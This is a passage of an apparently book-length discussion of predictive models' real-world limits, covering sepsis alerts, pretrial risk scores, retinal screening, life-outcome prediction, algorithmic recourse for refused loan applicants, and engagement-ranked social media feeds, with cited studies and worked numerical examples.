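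Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. The figures in the table are calculated from the paper's counts, with a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
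| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients, and 88 per cent of those alerts were false. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. Only 183 patients, 7 per cent of those with sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

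The two tests also measured different things, so the move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop. Researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

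A study that applied one method at nine hospitals in a single network provides better evidence that the setting matters. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combines these results with two others and reports an average AUC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7 per cent of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

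Some models lose little accuracy when used in a new setting. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's index for predicting which patients are about to deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own. The AUC of Epic's model for identifying who needs end-of-life care fell from 0.89 in Epic's tests to 0.76 in outside tests. Nobody could have predicted from Epic's figures which model would stay accurate.

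### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a successor to its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, the current international definition. The new model combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wang and colleagues write that Epic stopped selling the old one-size-fits-all model. In August 2025, however, more than 100 health care organisations still used it, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new one.

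Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed the successor model through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
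| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new sepsis model outperformed the old one at every site. But a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model performed worst at the two large referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complex conditions and more often develop sepsis late in their stay.

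The 60 per cent figure does not cover all sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on the score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study left out patients who became septic in that period. They made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches about 42 per cent of all cases.

### A risk score far from home

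The Public Safety Assessment estimates whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, had it built from nearly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, hoping it would work anywhere in the United States. In those data, 7 per cent of people with the highest violence score were arrested for a violent crime while on release. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* (2019) reports that the figure in Cook County, Illinois, was below 1 per cent, a more than tenfold difference.

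Wang and colleagues cite this as a difference in the base rate of violent reoffending, but the comparison covers only people whom the tool had flagged and a judge had released. Cook County's judges kept more than half of "high risk" defendants in jail, and those they released may have been the safer ones. New Jersey released 96 per cent of all defendants, and 14 per cent of those in its highest risk category were arrested for violence. But release rates can't explain the whole difference. Kentucky released a smaller share of defendants than Cook County (69 against 84 per cent), and 3 per cent of the people it flagged were arrested for violence.

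Suppose a tool flags half of the people who would commit a violent crime and 10 per cent of everyone else. When the base rate is lower, a smaller share of the people it flags would commit such a crime, even though the tool sorts people just as well.

- Where 5 per cent of 10,000 defendants would commit one, it flags 250 of them and 950 others. About 21 per cent of the flags are right.
- Where 0.5 per cent would, it flags 25 of them and 995 others. About 2.5 per cent of the flags are right.

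The AUC can be identical in the two places, so only a check of calibration on local cases would reveal the problem.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of *distribution shift* between the data a model was trained on and the setting where it is used. In the first, only the mix of people changes. A model that was right about each kind of person remains right, although its training data may include few of the people it is now used on most. In the second, people with the same recorded features have different prospects from those in the training data, so the model's estimates are wrong however much it learned from that data. Cook County's figures suggest the second kind, as do "zombie predictions", in which a tool built on older records overstates a risk that has since fallen. Text-message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as a quarter, so such a tool may report a risk of 40 per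 cent when the true figure is 30.

The remedy is to recalibrate, and Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, recommended that courts do so regularly. He doubted that many could, and asked how many judges even know how often defendants in their court fail to appear. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, for example, set out to test the tool across six of New Mexico's judicial districts, but unreliable jail records cut 53,268 potential cases to 10,872, all from two districts. Nobody yet knows how well the tool works in the other four. In the two districts tested, it predicted court appearances fairly well, with 90 per cent of the lowest-risk group appearing, against 48.5 per cent of the highest. It was weaker at predicting violence, the prediction most likely to keep someone in jail. Severson and colleagues advise the courts to keep using the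 tool and to retest it regularly.

### Conditions on the ward and in the clinic

A model can fail because of how people work, even when it is used on a population much like the one it was trained on. The classic case is Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In laboratory tests, it detected the disease in photographs of the retina about as well as specialists did. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics, where patients had sometimes waited ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. They published the results in 2020 as *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

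The software was designed to reject photographs too poor to judge. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, and the software rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images in the first six months. The study's rules sent those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day's lost work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected needless journeys. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Laboratory tests had measured the software's accuracy on readable photographs, which none of these problems affected.

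The team later changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed rejected images, which spared some patients the trip. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a larger study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The software found 91 per cent of the cases that threatened sight, while specialists reading the same photographs found 85 per cent. The study did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

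A sepsis model can score well when its evaluation leaves out false alarms from early in a patient's stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the successor to Epic's earlier sepsis model silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model had an AUC of 0.86 under the usual method, which uses one score per patient. For a patient who develops sepsis, that method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Nurses and doctors don't know in advance when onset will be. When the team evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

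Hospitals often manage frequent alerts by muting new ones for several hours after each alert. In a simulation of an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

### Lives that the records do not explain

The *Fragile Families Challenge* tested how far a detailed record of someone's life can predict what happens next. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The organisers gave competing teams 12,942 variables from this study on 4,242 families, along with some families' outcomes when the child was 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the other families: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or entered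 job training.

Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They scored the 160 teams by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The best team reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11 per cent smaller than that of someone who guesses the average every time (√0.8 is about 0.89).

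The organisers' benchmark used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, did only slightly better. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the data limited accuracy more than any team's method did.

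To find out what the data lacked, Lundberg and colleagues went back and interviewed 40 of the families, and published *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* in 2024. They divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The last term is *learning error*, the difference between the predictions of the model f and the best predictions possible from the recorded features X. A larger sample or a better algorithm can reduce it. The term before it is *irreducible error*, the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. The interviews revealed several sources of it, including events after the last survey and circumstances the survey did not cover. The pneumonia records similarly omitted how early patients with asthma had sought help.

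In the Challenge, six years separated the last interview from the outcomes, and 4,242 families is a small sample for machine learning, so the result does not prove that lives are unpredictable in general. Predicting sepsis in the next few hours, from measurements a hospital has just taken, is much easier. The result applies most directly to tools, such as those for child welfare or school dropout, that predict social outcomes over months or years from less detailed records than the Challenge used.

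### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, traces failures like these to abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper is about attempts to make models fair, but the five "traps" it describes also apply to attempts to make them accurate.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
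|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that produces the result | The laboratory tested readings of eye photographs, but not the clinics that had to take them |
| Portability | Assuming that a tool made for one social setting suits another | Cook County adopted a violence flag built on other places' cases |
| Formalism | Expecting a formula to settle the meaning of a contested idea | The flag stands for "dangerous", but people disagree about how much danger justifies jail |
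| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of people around it | Thai nurses steered patients away from the screening study |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer is a technical one | Dallas prosecutors adopted a presumption of release for minor charges, which needs no score |

The formalism trap is the hardest to escape by collecting data. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues that a 3 per cent risk of violence should not justify locking up a defendant if it would not justify locking up a person who faces no charge. A judge could learn from a perfectly calibrated tool that a defendant's risk is 3 per cent, but that would not settle whether the risk justifies detention.

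Selbst and colleagues advise developers to include people and institutions in what they model. But every model leaves something out, and an omission matters only if including what was left out would change the decision. Developers can't use the list of traps to tell in advance which omissions matter.

### Whether better data can supply the context

Defenders of predictive models reply that these are the faults of early systems, and that developers can now add the missing context. They usually propose more data, retraining on local records, or language models that read the notes staff write.

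More data of the same kind reduces only learning error. The Public Safety Assessment drew on hundreds of thousands of cases from 300 places, and its risk figures were still wrong for Cook County. A modest number of recent local cases would help there.

Local retraining has stronger support. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained Epic's successor model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and tested it on 198,494 later ones. Its AUC was 0.89 per patient and 0.84 when the team judged each prediction over the next eight hours, far above the 0.62 for the untuned model in Boston. The gap probably overstates the benefit of tuning because the Boston team used a harder test, comparing patients at the same hour of their stay. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned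 versions on the same patients.

The figure of 0.89 also depends heavily on easy cases. Sixty-eight per cent of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Doctors are more likely to be unsure about patients admitted from the emergency department, and for them the AUC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms and missed cases, 11 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC was also 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. But using the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures as the cut-off made no difference.

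Retraining a model cannot correct errors in the outcome it is trained to predict. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so a case that everyone misses is never recorded. An alert may also prompt those orders and so help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use.

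Language models can use clinical notes, which contain facts that no database column holds. In 2025 Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues described COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to an existing sepsis alarm. When the alarm's prediction for a patient is uncertain, the language model searches the notes for signs of other conditions that resemble sepsis. In a test on 2,500 encounters, the combination caught 72 per cent of cases, and 53 per cent of its alerts were right. It outperformed the original alarm, and results were similar when the team ran it on live patients. Doctors reviewed some of the false alarms by hand and found a bacterial infection in 62 per cent of them, so many of those alerts were still useful. The 53 per cent is not directly comparable with the 13 to 26 per cent for Epic's model, because the patients and counting methods differed, but it is a real gain from context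 that the older models ignored.

It is uncertain how far the gain extends to courts and welfare offices. A hospital patient's notes are long, recent and written by people looking for the cause of the illness. Bond hearings in Cook County often took less than a minute, which left little to write down. Notes also reflect the habits of the place where they were written, so a model that uses them needs local testing too. Notes about a nine-year-old cannot include later events, such as a parent's death when the child is twelve.

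## What a scored person can do to change the result

Even if a bank's records are complete, recent and local, a refused applicant may be able to do nothing except try another bank. The fifth premise of the argument against relying on accuracy is that an accuracy score leaves out people's choices, reasons and objections. Choices depend on *agency*, which here means a person's ability to foresee, influence and plan around decisions about themselves. Parents in West Dakota, the invented state that licenses teenage drivers by predicted risk, had little agency.

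### The cheapest route to approval

*Recourse* is a person's ability to obtain a better future decision by an action within reach. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call it "a precise notion of human agency" and define it as an optimisation problem. Let x be a person's features, f the model, and a a set of changes to the features. A(x) contains the changes that are feasible for someone with features x, which might include earning more but not becoming younger. The best route to approval is the solution to

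minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x).

If no feasible change leads to approval, the problem has no solution and the person has no recourse.

Suppose a bank uses the formula

score = income in €10,000s + 2 × years in current job − 4 × defaults in the last five years

and lends to anyone with at least 6 points. One applicant earns €30,000, has been in the same job for a year, and defaulted on a loan a year ago. The score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, five points short.

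A pay rise and a longer stay in a job have no common unit, so Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring how far a person must move relative to everyone else. One of their cost functions is the largest percentile shift that any single feature needs:

cost = max |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|,

where Q_j(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is v or lower. The costs in the table assume that incomes of €30,000, €40,000 and €80,000 are at the 40th, 60th and 95th percentiles, and that 1, 3 and 3.5 years in a job are at the 20th, 40th and 45th.

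| Route | Income | Years in job | Defaults | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €50,000 more | €80,000 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Stay 2.5 more years | €30,000 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Stay two more years and earn €10,000 more | €40,000 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.20 |

Removing the default would bring the score only to 5. The default will also take four years to drop out of the formula, and by then the applicant will have been in the job long enough to qualify.

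By this measure, the easiest route is to stay in the job two more years and get a modest pay rise, but an applicant who likes the job and is in no hurry might find it easier to wait the extra six months than to ask for more money. If the bank shared the list, the applicant could decide when to reapply and would see that another default would set the date back by two years.

### Refusals that nothing can change

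A second bank uses only age and past defaults. Its score is 10 minus the applicant's age in decades, minus 4 for every default they have ever had, and it also lends at 6 or above. A 30-year-old who defaulted a year ago scores 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. Age and lifetime defaults can only rise, and both lower the score, so this applicant will never score higher than 3. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls such a result a *fixed prediction*. If the bank counted only defaults in the last five years, the same person would score 6.6 at the age of 34 and get the loan.

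Ordinary training gives a developer no reason to avoid the second bank's model. The loss depends only on how well the features predict the target, so a feature that people can't change is just as useful as one they can, and may be more useful because they can't manipulate it.

Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes. Most borrowers repaid in every category except people of 60 or over who had applied before, of whom 15 repaid and 27 did not. The most accurate model refuses all 42 and is right about 102 of the 150 borrowers, or 68 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for lending to everyone. It also excludes those 42 people permanently, including the 15 who would have repaid, because they cannot change either feature.

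Developers can often avoid fixed predictions with little loss of accuracy. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying only a setting that controls how many features a model keeps. The error rate barely changed, but the models with fewer features left some people with no way to change their result. For the others, the median difficulty of changing it rose from 0.20 to 0.39 by the study's measure. They traced the fixed predictions to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested recording whether the person had defaulted recently instead.

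Unrepresentative training data can also make an unfavourable result harder to change. In another test, the team trained one model on borrowers of all ages and another only on those aged 35 or over. For the typical young adult with an unfavourable result, the measured difficulty of changing it was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

To detect fixed predictions, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of features that a person could reach and run the model on each. If every result is a refusal, the prediction is fixed. In their tests, they ruled out only changes that are impossible for everybody, such as lengthening a credit history without growing older. On data about 5,842 people from the credit-scoring company FICO, a random forest and a model using boosted decision trees both had an AUC of about 0.78, but the random forest left 31.3 per cent of refused applicants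 without recourse and the boosted trees 22.3 per cent. On data about 120,268 borrowers, the shares were 0.2 per cent for the random forest and 16.5 per cent for the boosted trees. A lender therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing one type of model, and has to run the check. The true shares are probably higher, because many applicants face personal limits that the test ignored.

Checking existing records for fixed predictions can miss people who have yet to apply. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore search for whole groups whose predictions are fixed. On the FICO data, checking only the people in the training records wrongly cleared 37 per cent of the groups tested. Their method needs only the model and a description of the people it will score, so they could apply it to Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool, whose formula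 is public although its data are not. They found two groups, defined by age and sex, that the tool can never rate as low risk, whatever their criminal history. The paper gives the example of men aged 21 to 25, so a man of 23 can do nothing to be rated low risk before he is sentenced.

Some models should give predictions that the scored person cannot change. Kothari and colleagues want this in content moderation, where a spammer could otherwise keep editing a post until it passed. A patient with a suspicious scan wants a correct diagnosis rather than advice on how to change it. Ustun and colleagues argue for recourse mainly in lending, hiring and social services. They add that a defendant predicted to reoffend should be able to reverse that prediction by clearing their criminal history, since otherwise some people would receive it because of their age alone.

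### When "had your income been higher" is no help

Lenders could tell refused applicants what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. Such *counterfactual explanations* ideally describe the smallest change in a person's features that would have produced a different result. Wachter and colleagues intended them to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. A lender can provide them without disclosing how its model works or knowing how one feature affects another.

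But a statement about the model may not describe anything a person can do. The bank could correctly tell the applicant with 1 point, "Had your income been €80,000, you would have been approved." But if the applicant takes a new job at that salary, time in the job falls to zero, the score is 8 + 0 − 4 = 4, and the bank refuses again. The new job would have to pay €100,000. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use a similar case and point out that an applicant who waits for a rise in the current job needs a smaller increase, because time in the job grows in the meantime.

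Software that ignores links between features can recommend impossible changes. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactual explanations, on the FICO data. For 42 per cent of the applicants whom the boosted-tree model refused, DiCE recommended changes that nobody could make. Some methods avoid this by starting from an action and working out its consequences. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a higher salary, which also increases savings. A person advised to raise each separately may be asked to do too much.

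Barocas and colleagues raise two further problems. A model may score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay in a job longer can lower their score by staying too long. An explanation that mentions only what is easiest to change may also leave out what mattered most. If an applicant lost most of their points for age, advice about income would wrongly suggest that the result had been within their control.

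### Raising the score without improving the outcome

Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice may be out of date by the time someone has followed it. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) object in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that this could be "a binding commitment to misclassification", because some actions raise a score without improving the outcome it predicts.

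Their example is a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops looks healthier to the model but is just as infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the real risk. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model gives the favourable prediction and Y = 1 that the favourable outcome is real, here that the visitor is not infected. Let do(a) mean that the person carries out action a, and let t be the required chance of success. Two kinds of advice then differ only in which of these they aim for:

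- **Causal recourse** recommends the cheapest action for which P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- **Improvement-focused recourse** recommends the cheapest action for which P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

The difference matters to applicants as well as institutions. Ustun and colleagues point out that a borrower who learns how to get a loan, but becomes no better able to repay it, may be worse off than if the lender had refused.

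Advice can also stop working because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that interviews programmers who have a master's degree or are often active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants learn that they can take the degree or post code regularly, which some tools do automatically.

Suppose 100 applicants without the degree are active on GitHub, and 80 of them are good programmers. Then 300 rejected applicants, 60 of them good programmers, install a posting tool. Now only 140 of the 400 active applicants, or 35 per cent, are good programmers. If the company retrains its model and interviews only people with at least an even chance of being good, it will reject all 400, including the 80 it was right to interview before. The degree remains a useful predictor because studying for it teaches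 people to program.

The 2025 paper proves that advice can fail in this way if it recommends changing the effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or if those effects influence which action it recommends. In the paper's experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often failed, while improvement-focused recourse kept working under a wide range of conditions.

A developer could instead change the model so that it rewards real improvement. In the framework of *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), people put more effort into a feature the more weight it has in the model and the easier it is to change. A model that gives a lot of weight to the number of credit cards therefore encourages people to open accounts they don't need. The paper proves that repeated retraining reaches a performatively stable model if people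 do not respond too strongly. In tests on credit data, accounting for causation reduced the incentive to manipulate features that do not affect repayment.

König and colleagues (2022) prefer to change the advice rather than the model, because features that are easy to manipulate can also predict very well. A hospital that ignored coughs would miss infections. Both approaches require knowledge of what causes the outcome, and a lender's records mostly show what tends to accompany repayment.

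### Advice that fits the person

An action that is feasible for most people may be impossible for someone in particular. A single parent may be unable to work longer hours, for instance, while another applicant could easily do so. Budde and colleagues therefore adapt the search for recourse to each person u. *Hard constraints* exclude features that the person cannot change. *Soft constraints* describe how difficult the others are, through a weight w for each feature i:

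cost_u = Σ w_{u,i} × cost of changing feature i.

Before the software recommends anything, each person marks what they cannot change and ranks or scores the rest by difficulty.

When the software applied hard constraints, its recommendations became considerably less likely to reverse the decision or to describe a realistic set of features. Soft constraints caused less trouble, but the software could still advise people to change what they found hardest to change. Taking individual limits into account also revealed differences between social groups in how hard the advice was to follow and how realistic it was. People's limits still matter, because a recommendation that someone cannot follow gives them no recourse.

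Barocas and colleagues describe an "autonomy paradox" in which a lender might need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to give useful advice, but collecting this information would itself reduce the applicant's freedom. People tell such things to their lawyers, who have a duty to act in their interest. A lender has no such duty and could recommend the changes that lead to its most profitable interest rate. Budde and colleagues' questionnaire is less intrusive because a person can mark longer hours as impossible without saying why.

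Some applicants could improve their result just by disclosing more. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) considers people who withhold information to protect their privacy or save time. Its method chooses which missing facts to request by weighing the burden of obtaining each one against how much that fact would help explain the decision and show how to get a better one.

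A more basic objection is that recourse takes the system's goal as given. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that transform a person and are hard to reverse. Ji argues that AI systems can make people feel they are choosing a future while weakening their ability to work out what they want. Recourse does not solve this, because it "usually begins once the target has already been fixed", whether the target is admission, credit or a job. A student can use it to learn how to become a stronger candidate for a computer science degree, but not whether the degree is worth wanting when AI is changing the work it leads to. Ji wants systems to acknowledge the limits of prediction, suit their guidance to people's circumstances, and make amends for lost alternatives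 when a recommended path fails.

This objection is weaker against a bank, since most applicants wanted a loan before the model scored them. But a bank's advice can still distort larger choices. Barocas and colleagues mention a person considering a new job for its better health insurance, who would be unwise to stay in their current job just to qualify under a lender's formula. Ji supports the argument with illustrative cases rather than measurements, so it is unclear how often AI systems weaken people's judgement in this way.

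### Judging a person by what others did

An applicant who has several ways to get approved may still object that the bank is judging them by what strangers did. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's puzzle of the gatecrashers, published in 1977, shows the appeal of this objection. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and the organisers sue one at random. This person probably did not pay, and the usual standard of proof in a civil case is "more likely than not", yet few people think the organisers should win.

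One explanation is that the evidence lacks *sensitivity*, meaning it would have been much the same if the conclusion had been false. Film of the spectator climbing a fence is sensitive, because it would not exist if the spectator had come in with a ticket. (Wachter and colleagues base counterfactual explanations on a related idea.) A risk score is insensitive, like the ticket count, because borrowers who repay can have the same score as borrowers who default. On this view, a bank that decides on the score alone has no evidence that distinguishes the applicant from others with the same features.

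Defenders of statistical evidence reply that ignoring it will harm more people if using it increases the share of correct decisions. Critics answer that a court that found against every spectator would also be right more often than wrong, but would still owe each of them evidence about their own actions.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued at length that all judgment generalises from other cases. A loan officer who trusts an applicant with a steady job is relying on how earlier customers with steady jobs behaved. Even film of someone climbing a fence is convincing only because cameras have usually been reliable. So it is wrong to say that people judge individuals while models judge only groups. But not all evidence is equal, because an applicant's missed payments result from something the applicant did, and their age does not.

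Requiring sensitive evidence for every prediction would also be too strict. A default that has not happened yet cannot have caused anything in today's records, so a bank that required such evidence could never refuse anyone as too risky. The objection is strongest where the state takes away something it owes to everyone. In New Jersey's highest risk category, 14 per cent of released defendants were arrested for violence. If that rate held for everyone in the category, a judge who detained them all would jail about six people who would not have been arrested for violence for every one who would.

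## Engagement metrics and what users want

A social media platform has to guess what each user wants, mainly from what the user has done before. The software that makes this guess, and then selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user, is called a *recommender system*. In April 2023 Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Platforms call such responses *engagement*.

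### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

A recommender usually combines its predictions into a weighted sum and shows the items with the highest totals first. Suppose a platform uses the formula

score = chance of a click + 10 × chance of a reply + 0.5 × expected minutes of viewing.

The table applies it to three items for one user. The last column shows how the user would rate each item out of 10 after some thought.

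| Item | Click | Reply | Minutes | Score | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting post about a party the user opposes | 30% | 8% | 0.6 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Friend's holiday photographs | 40% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 7 |
| Guide to an evening course the user has meant to take | 10% | 1% | 1.2 | 0.80 | 9 |

The insulting post comes first, although the user would endorse it least. Better predictions would not help, because every prediction in the table could already be exactly right. Reducing the weight of a reply from 10 to 2 would help a little, since the photographs would then come first, but the guide would still come last. Someone at the platform has to choose the weights, and they can't work out from past clicks which weights are right.

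Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which people report. In the example, the user has a revealed preference for the insulting post and a stated preference for the guide. A platform that ranks by engagement optimises for revealed preferences. Revealed preferences are a reasonable proxy for what users value only if users generally choose what they value.

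### When temptation drives the choice

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having two "selves", one impulsive and one that plans ahead. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips but may hope the host won't refill it. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, so its failures do not come from greed.

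The user looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item is tempting enough that the user moves straight on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the planning self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the user can still benefit from more, and until that stops, an item is worth v on average. The same time spent elsewhere is worth W. A visit therefore contains 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items on average, followed by p/(1 − p) items that the user looks at only out of temptation. The net benefit of the visit is

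(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The planning self can foresee all this and opens the app only if the net benefit is positive. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| More satisfying | 0.50 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 (29 if the user came) | 0 (−9 if the user came) |

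Making content more satisfying and making it more tempting lengthen visits by similar amounts, but added satisfaction doubles the user's benefit while added temptation nearly eliminates it. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the two changes apart. If it keeps adding temptation, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that some engaging content is good for users. They explain how engagement metrics could mislead a well-meaning platform, but do not measure how often this happens.

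A platform could try recommending only what is good for people. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, explain why this often fails. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service and returned it four months later, unwatched. In their model, each item has an enrichment u, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the highest value of

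λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose λ is 0.3.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Good drama | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Prank videos | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Leaving for another app | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, the user leaves for another app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the drama, the user watches it and gets 6. Adding the prank videos would cut this to 2. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user might do. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best choice may be to recommend nothing. The model suits film and video services better than social media feeds, where people see almost everything the platform puts in front of them.

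### What Twitter's algorithm selected

Milli and colleagues tested whether an engagement-based feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. The most recent tweets reflected each user's own choice of accounts, so comparing the two sets helped to separate the algorithm's effect from that choice.

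The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much ratings of the recent tweets varied.
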